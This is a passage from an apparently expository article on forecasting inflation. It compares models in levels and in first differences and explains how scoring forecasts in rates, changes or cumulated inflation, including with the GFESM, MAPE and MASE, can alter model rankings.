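| Average of the last four quarters | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Drifting trend, changing variances | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Drifting trend, θ from the last ten years | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Autoregression in differences, RMSE | 1.72 | 1.89 | 2.38 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The four-quarter average forecasts very poorly one quarter ahead in the 1970s and well at longer horizons after 1984, as the weights imply. The drifting-trend model forecasts well in both periods. Its version with changing variances has some advantage because Stock and Watson set one of its parameters using the whole sample, but the ten-year version does nearly as well without that advantage.

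Autoregressions can in principle imitate the drifting-trend model, but they forecast less accurately. Stock and Watson attribute this to finite samples. To move its forecast by only 0.35 points after a one-point surprise, an autoregression in differences needs many lags with sizeable coefficients. A short autoregression omits some of these lags, a long one has more coefficients to estimate, and the estimates are biased towards zero in either case.

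The gains are uncertain, though. After 1984, the four-quarter average's ratio of mean squared errors is 0.89 at the four-quarter horizon, with a standard error of 0.18. The ranking is also different for the CPI, where the relative RMSE for the same period and horizon is 1.03 for the trend with changing variances, 0.92 for the ten-year version and 0.88 for the four-quarter average. A fixed model that Nelson and Schwert had estimated on data from 1953 to 1971 had the lowest relative RMSE, at 0.84.

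Stock and Watson did not score an autoregression in levels, so none of this tests levels against differences. In *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006) did run that test. They forecast American inflation a year ahead with time-series models, Phillips curves and models based on interest rates, and estimated most of them twice, on quarterly inflation and on its change. They measured inflation with three versions of the CPI and with the deflator for personal consumption, and scored the forecasts over two periods, 1985 to 2002 and 1995 to 2002.

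Among the time-series models, the best one in levels was always more accurate than the best one in differences. For the Phillips curves and interest-rate models, the choice hardly mattered with the headline CPI or the CPI without housing costs, but the versions that used past changes were more accurate with the core CPI and the consumption deflator.

The time-series result is weaker evidence for levels than it appears. Ang and colleagues group the random walk, in Atkeson and Ohanian's annual form, with the levels models, and they call it a serious competitor after 1995. For core inflation in those years, a model in differences had an RMSE 35 percent below that of their benchmark in levels. The levels model that beat it was therefore not the benchmark, and may have been the random walk, which has no fixed mean.

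That benchmark was an ARMA(1,1), an AR(1) with one extra term that filters out temporary noise. It was usually their best time-series model, and it is closely related to the drifting-trend model. When Stock and Watson estimated the same kind of model without imposing a unit root, ρ was 0.99 in both periods. At that value, a levels forecast moves less than a tenth of the way back to the mean over eight quarters. Both studies favour a model that discounts noise in the latest figure, although they seem to disagree about differencing. For postwar American data, discounting that noise matters more than whether ρ is 0.99 or 1.

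Surveys beat all of these models for consumer prices after 1985. Ang and colleagues also checked an earlier period with the Livingston survey of economists, whose RMSE was 21 percent below the ARMA model's in 1986–2002 but 5 percent above it in 1960–1985. A forecaster who anchors a model on a survey should therefore not assume that the survey has always been accurate.

For emerging economies, Duncan and Martínez-García tried using the first difference of inflation in their factor models and Phillips curves and got no better results. Lengthening the benchmark average did help. Of the averages over 4, 8, 12 and 16 quarters, the 8-quarter average did best against the rival models. This is consistent with mean inflation shifting occasionally and quarterly figures being noisy.

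Long memory suggests a compromise between levels and first differences. Hassler and Pohle tested models with a fractional order of integration, d, on inflation and financial volatility. Because d is very difficult to estimate, they fixed it at 0.5, halfway between levels (d = 0) and first differences (d = 1). Models with this fixed value forecast better than almost every model without long memory and, in small samples, better than models with an estimated d. A d of 0.5 puts weights of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.063 on the last three deviations from the mean, and small weights on many earlier ones.

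Hassler and Pohle also cite a 1994 simulation study by Smith and Yadav, in which the true d ranged from 0.7 to 1.3. Differencing too much made forecasts only slightly less accurate, whereas differencing too little could reduce accuracy considerably more. But series with a d of 0.7 or more are non-stationary, so the result provides little evidence about a country whose inflation returns quickly to a target.

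### After the surge of 2021 and 2022

Because of the inflation surge, a British test period that ends in late 2022 will favour differencing, and one that starts then will favour levels. Year-on-year inflation in Britain was 4.2 percent in October 2021, 11.1 percent a year later and 4.6 percent a year after that. A no-change forecast made in October 2021 for the following October would have been 6.9 points too low. An AR(1) forecast in levels, with an illustrative mean of 2 percent and monthly ρ of 0.9, would have been 8.5 points too low. Over the next year, the no-change forecast would have been 6.5 points too high, while the levels forecast of 4.6 percent would have been almost exactly right.

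Inflation has been more persistent since the pandemic, which has narrowed the random walk's disadvantage at short horizons. De Michelis and colleagues' estimate of ρ for the United States rose from −0.11 to 0.59. By the formula above, this rise cuts the random walk's excess RMSE from 50 to 12 percent at one quarter, but only from 41 to 34 percent at four quarters.

There is still little direct evidence on whether to forecast inflation in levels or in first differences. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, the two most accurate euro-area forecasts at the shortest horizon both came from differenced models, so the difference in their accuracy is not evidence about forecasting in levels. The study also checked whether the forecasts' stated probabilities matched how often events occurred. The no-change forecast and simple autoregressions generally passed. Larger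 Bayesian models were systematically overconfident and clearly failed in the euro area during the inflation surge. So far, the post-pandemic evidence gives no reason to abandon simple models, but it does not establish which one to use.

### Letting a unit-root test choose

A forecaster could run a unit-root test on each country's training sample, then use first differences if the test does not reject a unit root and levels if it does. *Unit-Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (Diebold and Kilian, 2000) used simulated AR(1) series with a trend to compare this rule with always differencing and always using levels. Following the test routinely beat always differencing. Whether it also beat always using levels depended on the sample size, the forecast horizon and the persistence of the series.

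The tests often fail to detect stationarity, but mainly when ρ is close to 1, where differencing does little harm. When ρ is 0.8, wrongly differencing would raise the mean squared error at twelve periods by 87 percent, but with 100 observations the test usually prevents this. When ρ is 0.99, the test is almost no help, but differencing raises the error by only 6 percent, and by less once estimation error in the levels model is counted. The troublesome cases lie in between. When ρ is 0.95, the test still usually leads to differencing, which raises the error at twelve periods by up to 30 percent.

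Diebold and Kilian simulated series with constant parameters, but real inflation has breaks. A shift in the mean can make a stationary series look as if it has a unit root. The test result is then wrong, but differencing the series happens to protect the forecasts against an outdated mean. A test that allows for breaks may correctly classify inflation as stationary around a shifting mean, but the forecaster then has to use the latest mean in the model. Fitting an AR(1) with a single mean to the whole sample after such a test would lose the protection of differencing without bringing the mean up to date.

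The rule has another drawback in comparisons across countries. If the test leads to levels in Chile and differences in Colombia, the "model" in the final ranking is a procedure that includes the test, and its score partly reflects the test. This is legitimate as long as the evaluator reruns the test at every forecast origin, using only the data available then.

### Why the choice matters more in machine learning

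In ordinary regression, the way a forecaster writes down the predictors makes no difference if the information stays the same. Regressing inflation on its last two values gives the same forecast as regressing it on the last value and the last change, because

β₁πₜ + β₂πₜ₋₁ = (β₁ + β₂)πₜ − β₂(πₜ − πₜ₋₁)

In ordinary linear regression, switching between levels and first differences changes the forecasts only if the forecaster drops information, for example by keeping the change and leaving out the level. With most machine learning methods, the switch can change the forecasts even if no information is dropped. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2021), in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, explain that these methods explicitly or implicitly shrink coefficients towards zero, and that transforming the data changes what a zero coefficient means.

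If mean inflation is 2 percent, current inflation is 6 percent, and ordinary regression estimates ρ at 0.9, the forecast is 5.6 percent. A penalty that shrinks every coefficient by a fifth changes this forecast in a way that depends on the target. If the target is the inflation rate, the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the forecast falls to 4.88 percent. If the target is the change in inflation, the coefficient on the deviation from the mean shrinks from −0.1 to −0.08 and the forecast rises to 5.68 percent. The two forecasts differ by 0.8 percentage points, although the data and the penalty are the same. Heavier shrinkage moves the levels forecast towards the sample mean and the differences forecast towards the random walk.

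In tree-based methods such as the random forest, each tree sorts past periods into groups and forecasts the average of the target within a group. A random forest trained on inflation rates therefore cannot forecast a rate above the highest one in its training data. One trained on changes in inflation can, because the forecaster adds the predicted change to the current rate. For a country at the start of an unprecedented surge, the choice between rates and changes could alone decide how the method ranks.

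Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ran a large experiment on American monthly data. They forecast ten series, including the CPI, at six horizons from 1 to 24 months. The test period was January 1980 to December 2017, and they re-estimated the models every month on all data since 1960. They combined five machine learning methods with 16 sets of predictors built from the same database:

- **Standard transformations**, such as growth rates and first differences.
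- **Factors**, a few combinations of series that summarise most of the common movement in the standard data.
- **Raw series**, which for prices means the index itself and not the inflation rate.
- **Moving averages**, over windows of increasing length, of the transformed series.

Shrinking the coefficients on moving averages sensibly pulls the weights of neighbouring months towards each other, whereas shrinking the coefficients on separate lags treats each month as probably irrelevant. A twelve-month average of past inflation is also Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast, so a method that includes it as a predictor can reproduce their forecast with a single coefficient.

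The choice of predictors greatly affected the accuracy of the linear methods' one-month-ahead forecasts of consumer prices. The table shows the RMSEs of CPI forecasts relative to those of a standard factor model.

| Predictors | Elastic net | Linear boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Factors and raw series | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Factors and moving averages | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
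| Standard transformations | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Factors, standard transformations and moving averages | 1.19 | 1.14 | 0.98 |

The wrong set of predictors turned the elastic net's 3 percent gain into a 19 percent loss but hardly changed the random forest's scores. At longer horizons, the best forecast of CPI inflation was usually a random forest that used only the factors. At 6 to 12 months, forecasting average inflation over the whole horizon directly worked better than forecasting each month and averaging the results, although the opposite was true for most measures of real activity.

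Adding raw series barely improved CPI forecasts in this table, apart from a modest gain for linear boosting. The raw series were price indices, so this comparison doesn't test the inflation rate against its change. When a study reports that one machine learning method beats another, the data transformation may explain the result, so it is worth checking whether both methods had the same predictors and the same target.

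Medeiros and colleagues faced this problem in their 91-country study with Bolivia, Brazil and Peru, which they classified as hyperinflation countries because monthly inflation there reached 50 percent at least once. When they used these countries' inflation to predict inflation elsewhere, they took its first difference so that a few enormous values would not dominate. When they forecast inflation in the three countries themselves, they kept it in levels so that the target was the same in all 91 countries. They report that their results are not sensitive to whether the three series are differenced as predictors. This is perhaps unsurprising with 88 other countries in the data, and it does not show how differencing the targets would have affected the results.

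## When scoring in first differences changes the ranking

A forecast of 3 percent inflation for next month, made when inflation is 2.5 percent, is also a forecast that inflation will rise by half a percentage point. An evaluator can score either the level or the change. The two scores are sometimes identical, but sometimes they produce opposite rankings of the models from the same forecasts.

### One period ahead

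Let F be the forecast for period t + 1, made in period t. The predicted change is F − πₜ, so the error in the change is

(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ) − (F − πₜ) = πₜ₊₁ − F

which is also the error in the inflation rate. In Country L, for example, model A predicted changes of 0, 0.3 and −0.5 points for periods 6 to 8, and the actual changes were −0.1, 0.4 and −0.7. The errors are −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, as before.

Scoring one-period-ahead forecasts in differences does not change any RMSE or MAE, so the rankings stay the same. The problem of scale also remains. Model B still has the lower average RMSE over L and H, and scoring Gondauri's one-year-ahead forecasts by the change in annual inflation would leave the AR(1) model's RMSE for Turkey at 73.5 points.

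The starting value also cancels at longer horizons if the evaluator scores the total change since the forecast was made. For example, a forecast made in November 2026 of Swiss inflation in November 2027 has the same error whether the evaluator scores the rate or its change over that year.

To calculate the predicted change, the evaluator has to subtract the latest actual rate, not the previous forecast, from the new forecast. In L, Model A forecast a rate of 0.5 percent for period 7 when the actual rate for period 6 was known to be 0.2 percent, so it predicted a rise of 0.3 points. Subtracting A's period 6 forecast of 0.3 percent instead gives a rise of 0.2 points, which doubles the error for period 7 from 0.1 to 0.2 points.

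Some other statistics do change when one-period-ahead forecasts are scored in first differences instead of levels. Hendry's example is R², the share of variance a model explains. If inflation follows an AR(1) model with ρ = 0.9, the best forecast explains 81 percent of the variance of the inflation rate but only 5 percent of the variance of its change. A study that reports an R² of 0.05 for changes may therefore have forecasts just as good as one that reports 0.81 for levels.

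### When the starting value is uncertain

The cancellation also requires that the forecaster knew the starting value. In *Summary Measures and Types of Error*, Zarnowitz (1967) studied annual forecasts of American gross national product (GNP) whose makers had to estimate the current year's figure as well as the next year's. The ranking of two of the sets, F and G, reverses when they are scored in first differences instead of levels. The figures are for 1953 to 1963, in billions of dollars, and a negative average error means the forecasts were too low.

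| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, level of GNP | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Mean absolute error, change in GNP | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Average error, starting value | −2.5 | −1.2 |
| Average error, change | −2.3 | 3.0 |
| Average error, level | −4.8 | 1.8 |

F put the starting value too low and then predicted too little growth, so both errors made its forecast of the level too low. G also started too low but predicted too much growth, so its errors partly offset each other. G therefore forecast the level of GNP more accurately, even though F forecast the change more accurately.

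Inflation forecasters don't know the current rate exactly when they work before the latest figure is out, or with figures that statisticians later revise, such as seasonally adjusted rates. An evaluator who scores changes then has to find out what the forecaster thought the current rate was. Zarnowitz often had to guess, because several forecasters had not reported it.

### Several periods ahead

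Beyond the first period, "the change in inflation" usually means the change from one future period to the next. The forecaster doesn't know inflation in either period, so the error in the change is the error at horizon h minus the error at horizon h − 1. Suppose one forecast is always 1 point too low, and another alternates between 0.6 points too low and 0.6 points too high. The table shows their errors over four periods, in percentage points.

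| Forecast | Scored on | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | inflation rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wavering | inflation rate | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Steady | one-period change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wavering | one-period change | 0.6 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.08 |

The wavering forecast is clearly better than the steady one for the inflation rate but clearly worse for its change. The MAE ranking also reverses, because the steady forecast's MAE falls from 1 in levels to 0.25 in first differences, while the wavering forecast's rises from 0.6 to 1.05. After the first period, the steady forecast gets every change exactly right because its constant bias cancels.

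More generally, let M₁ and M₂ be the mean squared errors at two neighbouring horizons and C the average product of the two errors. The mean squared error of the change between them is

M₁ + M₂ − 2C

When forecast changes are calculated from forecast levels, the error in each change is the current level error minus the previous one. The mean squared error in changes is therefore M₁ + M₂ − 2C, where M₁ and M₂ are the mean squares of the current and previous level errors, and C is the mean of their product. If M₁ and M₂ are equal and r is C divided by either of them, this becomes 2(1 − r) × M₁. Scoring in changes therefore favours forecasts whose errors persist from one period to the next and penalises those whose errors keep switching sign.

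Adding up the errors has the opposite effect. With logarithmic rates, the error in the total price rise over several periods is the sum of the errors in each period's inflation. After four periods, that error is 4 points for the steady forecast and zero for the wavering one.

Many evaluators choose between these scales without noticing. The one-month change in the year-on-year rate is the monthly rate minus the rate for the same month a year earlier, which the forecaster already knows at horizons of up to twelve months. At those horizons, scoring year-on-year forecasts by their one-month changes is the same as scoring the monthly inflation rates they imply, again in logarithms. Two evaluators with identical forecasts can therefore rank the models differently, for example at six months, if one scores year-on-year inflation and the other scores month-on-month inflation.

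### How the AR(1) model loses its advantage

Differencing can also remove nearly all of the gap in accuracy between two models without changing their ranking. When the forecaster knows the mean, the ratio of the random walk's mean squared error for the inflation rate to the AR(1) model's is 2 / (1 + ρʰ) at a horizon of h periods. With ρ at 0.9, the random walk's error is 56 percent higher at twelve periods.

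For the change in the last of the h periods, the random walk predicts zero, so its mean squared error is the variance of a one-period change, 2V × (1 − ρ). The AR(1) model predicts that inflation will move by −(1 − ρ)ρʰ⁻¹ × (πₜ − μ), as a little more of today's deviation fades. This lowers its mean squared error by V × (1 − ρ)² × ρ²ʰ⁻², and the ratio becomes

random walk divided by AR(1): 2 / [2 − (1 − ρ) × ρ²ʰ⁻²]

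| Scored on (ρ = 0.9) | 1 period ahead | 4 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rate | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| One-period change | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.005 |

With inflation at 6 percent and a mean of 2 percent, the AR(1) model predicts that inflation will fall by only 0.13 points in the twelfth period. New shocks are much larger than that, so an evaluator scoring in first differences would need more than a thousand forecasts to tell the two models apart, even though their forecasts of the inflation rate differ by 2.9 points.

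Scoring one-period changes beyond the first period gives several popular forecasts identical scores, however much their predicted rates differ. The random walk, the average of the last four quarters and the drifting-trend model each forecast a constant rate for all future periods, so they all predict zero change after the first period. A forecast of 50 percent inflation in every period would get the same score.

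An AR(1) model with the true parameters is never less accurate than the random walk on average, because its forecast has the lowest mean squared error for the rate, the change and any other weighted combination of future inflation rates. A wrong mean alone does not reverse the ranking either, because the random walk becomes more accurate than the model at the same size of error in the mean on both scales.

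The ranking can reverse when the estimate of ρ is also wrong. In the earlier example, an inflation target lowered the country's mean inflation from 6 to 2 percent, and the forecaster fitted one AR(1) model to the whole sample. At a four-quarter horizon, the model's RMSE for the inflation rate is slightly lower than the random walk's (1.35 against 1.37 points), but its RMSE for the change in the final quarter is slightly higher (1.01 against 1.00).

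### Reversals with real inflation

The table shows an example using actual British inflation figures, though only for one pair of forecasts. It extends the no-change and AR(1) forecasts of October 2021 to a second year, using the same illustrative AR(1) model as before.

| | Actual | No-change forecast | AR(1) forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, October 2022 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Inflation, October 2023 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
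| Change between the two | −6.5 | 0 | −0.4 |

For October 2023, the no-change forecast misses the inflation rate by 0.4 points and the AR(1) forecast misses it by 2.4. For the change over the preceding year, the AR(1) forecast has the smaller error, 6.1 points against 6.5, because it predicted a fall. However, it predicted a fall from 2.6 percent, while the actual rate fell from a peak of 11.1 percent.

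Few published inflation studies seem to score the same forecasts in both levels and first differences. The ranking reversal that Nason and Palasciano found for Britain came from replacing the RMSE with a percentage error, and both measures used the year-on-year rate as the target.

Changing the scoring method can also leave a ranking unchanged. In *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy*, Martinez (2017) compared the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared for policy meetings, with four theory-based models of the economy. Martinez scored each horizon separately and then scored the whole path, including how errors at different horizons move together. For inflation, the Greenbook was ahead under both methods. For interest rates, it had a solid lead at the separate horizons, but the models added value in forecasting the path.

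### Percentage errors can reverse after one period

The MAPE divides each error by the actual value, and differencing changes that value even when the error stays the same. Suppose inflation goes from 10 to 10.1 and then to 5.1 percent, and two models each forecast one period ahead. The first model has absolute errors of 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points, and the second has absolute errors of 0.5 percentage points in both periods.

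| Model | MAPE on the inflation rate | MAPE on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of 0.1 and 1.0 | 10.3% | 60% |
| Errors of 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.4% | 255% |
| Random walk | 49.5% | 100% |

In the first period inflation changed by only 0.1 points, so the second model's error of half a point counts as 500 percent. That single percentage makes the model look far worse than the random walk, whose errors were 0.1 and 5 points. The random walk always scores 100 percent one period ahead because its error equals the change in inflation.

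Inflation often moves by a tenth of a point or not at all, so relative errors in first differences are often large or undefined. From October to November 2026, Swiss inflation fell from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. A forecast that missed November by 0.1 points had an error of 7 percent of the rate but 100 percent of the change. Had the rate stayed at 1.5, the error relative to the change would have been undefined.

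Differencing also changes how much each country counts. In the running example, model A keeps the lower average, but the scores for Country H are about ten times as high as before:

| MAPE (percent) | L: A | L: B | H: A | H: B | Average: A | Average: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rate | 89 | 200 | 14 | 11 | 52 | 105 |
| One-period change | 51 | 144 | 142 | 107 | 97 | 125 |

The weighted MAPE is much safer in first differences. One period ahead, it divides the total absolute error by the total absolute change, which is the random walk's total absolute error, so it equals the relative MAE. In the example with inflation at 10, 10.1 and 5.1 percent, it is 22 percent for the first model and 20 percent for the second, so it ranks them in the same order as the MAE.

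### Scaled errors and the weight of each country

With the MASE, scoring in first differences cannot change one-period-ahead rankings within a country, because the errors stay the same and all models share one scale. But the scale grows, because it becomes the average of |πₜ − 2πₜ₋₁ + πₜ₋₂|, the absolute change in the change in inflation, instead of the average absolute change in inflation.

If inflation follows an AR(1) model with variance V, the correlation between rates one period apart is ρ and between rates two periods apart ρ². The variances are then

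one-period change: V × (2 − 2ρ) = 2V × (1 − ρ)

change in the change: V × (6 − 8ρ + 2ρ²) = 2V × (1 − ρ) × (3 − ρ)

If inflation follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ and normally distributed shocks, the average absolute values of its first and second differences are each about 0.8 times their standard deviations. Differencing therefore multiplies the scale, which is the mean absolute error of a no-change forecast, by √(3 − ρ), apart from sampling error. The factor is 1.73 when ρ is 0, 1.58 when it is 0.5, 1.45 when it is 0.9 and 1.41 for a random walk.

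Scoring in first differences lowers every model's MASE because the scale then comes from a poorer naive rule, which predicts that inflation will change by as much as it did last time. If inflation is a random walk, the no-change forecast has an expected MASE of about 1 when scored on the inflation rate but 0.71 when scored on the change in that rate. A reader who takes 1 as the dividing line would see skill in the second figure, although the forecast is the same.

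Scoring in first differences increases the scale more for countries with less persistent inflation, so those countries lose weight in a cross-country average. Suppose one country has a ρ of 0 and another has a ρ of 0.9. One model's MASEs for the inflation rate are 0.75 and 1.20 in the two countries, and a rival's are 0.95 and 1.02. The first model leads on these scores, with an average of 0.975 against 0.985. The rival leads when both are scored on the change in inflation, with an average of 0.626 against 0.631.

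The ranking changed in that example only because the models were nearly tied, since for AR(1) series with ρ between 0 and 1 the factor varies only from 1.41 to 1.73. In the running example, both scales roughly double, from 0.275 to 0.6 points in L and from 8.75 to 17.7 in H, because the changes in the training samples alternate in sign. Model A still ranks first, with an average of 0.34 against 0.45. Using the geometric mean over countries also avoids this change in ranking.

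### A measure that ignores the choice of scale

Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, made this dependence on scale into a general criticism. Rewriting a linear model from levels into differences, or into some other combination of its variables, doesn't change what it predicts, but the mean squared error depends on which form is scored. One method can have the lowest error in levels, a second in differences and a third in some other combination.

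Their 1995 follow-up gave an example with several related variables. According to *Long-run forecasting in multicointegrated systems* (Siliverstovs, Engsted and Haldrup, 2002), it compared a correct model, which included the long-run relationships between the variables, with a model in differences that left them out. When the evaluator scored the forecasts in differences, the correct model did better only at the shortest horizons.

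Clements and Hendry proposed an alternative, the generalised forecast error second moment (GFESM). For each forecast origin n, the evaluator stacks the errors at horizons 1 to H in a column, Eₙ. With N origins, the measure is a determinant:

GFESM = det[(E₁E₁′ + E₂E₂′ + … + E_N E_N′) / N]

The diagonal of this matrix contains the mean squared errors at each horizon, and the other entries contain the average products of errors at different horizons. With one inflation series and two horizons, the determinant is M₁M₂ − C². Replacing the second error by its difference from the first changes M₂ to M₁ + M₂ − 2C and C to C − M₁, and the determinant is

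M₁ × (M₁ + M₂ − 2C) − (C − M₁)² = M₁M₂ − C²

as before. Here is an invented comparison, again between a forecast with persistent errors and one whose errors tend to switch sign:

| | Persistent errors | Switching errors |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ and M₂ | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Total squared error, inflation rate | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Total squared error, one-period changes | 1.2 | 2.4 |
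| GFESM on either scale | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The GFESM gives the same ranking in levels and first differences, unlike the mean squared error, but that ranking may not be the one a user needs. It favours the forecast with persistent errors, even though that forecast's mean squared error for the inflation rate is two thirds higher at both horizons. This is because the GFESM, M₁M₂ − C², equals M₁ × (M₂ − C²/M₁), so an error at the second horizon counts only to the extent that the error at the first does not predict it.

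For the AR(1) model and the random walk, the GFESM falls between the two extremes. With known parameters, ρ = 0.9 and twelve horizons, the random walk's GFESM is 63 percent higher than the AR(1) model's, or about 4 percent per horizon after taking the twelfth root.

### Objections to the GFESM

Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, recount a dispute over how much weight the GFESM gives short horizons. If the forecaster knows all the parameters and the error variance is constant, the GFESM depends only on the one-period-ahead errors. Critics, including Robert Engle, objected that it gives these errors too much weight. Defenders replied that the result fails when forecasters estimate their parameters or the variance changes, and that under the same conditions the ordinary mean squared error also depends on the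 one-period-ahead errors.

A more practical difficulty is that the determinant is zero whenever there are more stacked errors than forecast origins, however good or bad the forecasts are. One inflation series with eight quarterly horizons needs at least eight origins, and preferably many more. Duncan and Martínez-García's 14 countries and 12 quarterly horizons would give 168 errors per origin, but their test period has only 55 origins with outcomes at all 12 horizons. Hendry and Martinez found in simulations that the usual estimate becomes biased and imprecise even before it reaches zero, which can distort the rankings. Their own estimator usually ranks the forecasts correctly in small samples, but it loses the exact invariance that the measure was meant to provide.

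In *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Fildes (1995) rejected the GFESM on three broader grounds. First, they argued that Clements and Hendry had judged it by invariance and ignored other important criteria. Armstrong and Collopy's 1992 tests had also considered reliability, protection against outliers and usefulness for decisions. Their second objection was that the evidence for the GFESM came from a simulation with no obvious relation to real data. Their third was that the GFESM builds on the mean squared error, which earlier empirical work had already shown to be a poor basis for comparing methods.

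The third objection is serious for a panel of countries but weaker for a single country with a long and fairly calm record. Hendry concedes that invariance is useful but "not compelling", and adds that researchers often report several measures. Clements and Hendry's diagnosis holds even if one rejects their remedy.

A stricter check, which does not use the determinant, requires one model to have a lower mean squared error than the other for every weighted combination of the stacked errors. A model that passes ranks higher in levels, in first differences and in cumulated inflation. Neither forecast in the table above passes, so the choice of scale can reverse their ranking.

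### Forecasts that hang together

Christoffersen and Diebold (1996), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, concluded instead that the measure should reflect whatever the user values. They studied cointegrated series, which each have a unit root but stay close to one another in the long run. Inflation rates in two countries of a currency area might behave this way.

Economists had widely believed that modelling such series together improves long-horizon forecasts. Christoffersen and Diebold proved that on the usual measure, the sum of the mean squared errors, the advantage over separate models disappears as the horizon grows, provided that the separate models have the right number of unit roots.

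In their simplest example, applied to inflation, the first country's inflation is a random walk, and the second country's equals it plus a temporary gap. The random walk's shocks and the gap have equal variances. A joint model forecasts a gap of zero, while separate models let part of today's gap persist in the forecasts. The table shows the separate models' mean squared error divided by the joint model's.

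| Scored on | 1 period ahead | 12 periods ahead | 50 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inflation rates | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Gap between the countries | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Gap, plus one country's one-period change | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

At long horizons, shocks common to both countries dominate the measure in the first row. They cancel in the second row, so the joint model's better forecast of the gap shows at every horizon. Christoffersen and Diebold prefer a measure like the one in the last row, because scoring only the gap would ignore how accurate the inflation forecasts themselves are.

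Earlier simulations had seemed to favour joint modelling at long horizons because they compared the joint model with an unrestricted model in levels, whose estimates tend to understate persistence. A model in differences, which ignores the link between the series, did as well as the joint model at long horizons on the usual measure, but worse at every horizon on the combined measure.

### Choosing the scale from the forecast's use

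A central bank with a target for year-on-year inflation needs to know what that rate will be in one or two years, so the evaluator should score forecasts of the rate, even if every competing model is in first differences. If the bank instead wants to know how far inflation will have fallen by then, the ranking by RMSE or MAE will be the same, because the starting value cancels out of the forecast error.

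A trade union negotiating a three-year wage agreement cares about the total rise in prices. A forecast that puts inflation in the wrong quarter does the union little harm if the total is right, and cumulated errors reflect this. The wavering forecast would therefore suit the union better than the steady one.

One-period changes suit users who need to know when prices will change. An investor who trades on the next few monthly price figures wants to know which month a tax rise or an energy price cut will show up in. For that investor, a forecast with the right monthly pattern may be more useful even if its average is slightly wrong. For a company exposed to the exchange rate between two countries, the gap between their inflation rates may matter more than either rate.

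If inflation has a unit root, errors in forecasts of the inflation rate grow with the horizon, so an average over horizons mostly reflects the longest ones. Reporting each horizon separately solves this problem and keeps the differences between models that scoring one-period changes would hide. A unit root alone is therefore not a reason to score changes. The MAPE should not be used on changes.

If the forecasts have no single use, the inflation rate is the sensible default scale for a cross-country ranking, provided it is chosen before the scores are calculated. Adding scores for one-period changes and cumulated inflation in an appendix takes little extra work. When a published study reports evaluating "changes in inflation", it helps to check whether it means the change since the forecast date or the change from one future period to the next, because only the second can reverse a ranking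 by RMSE when the starting value is known.
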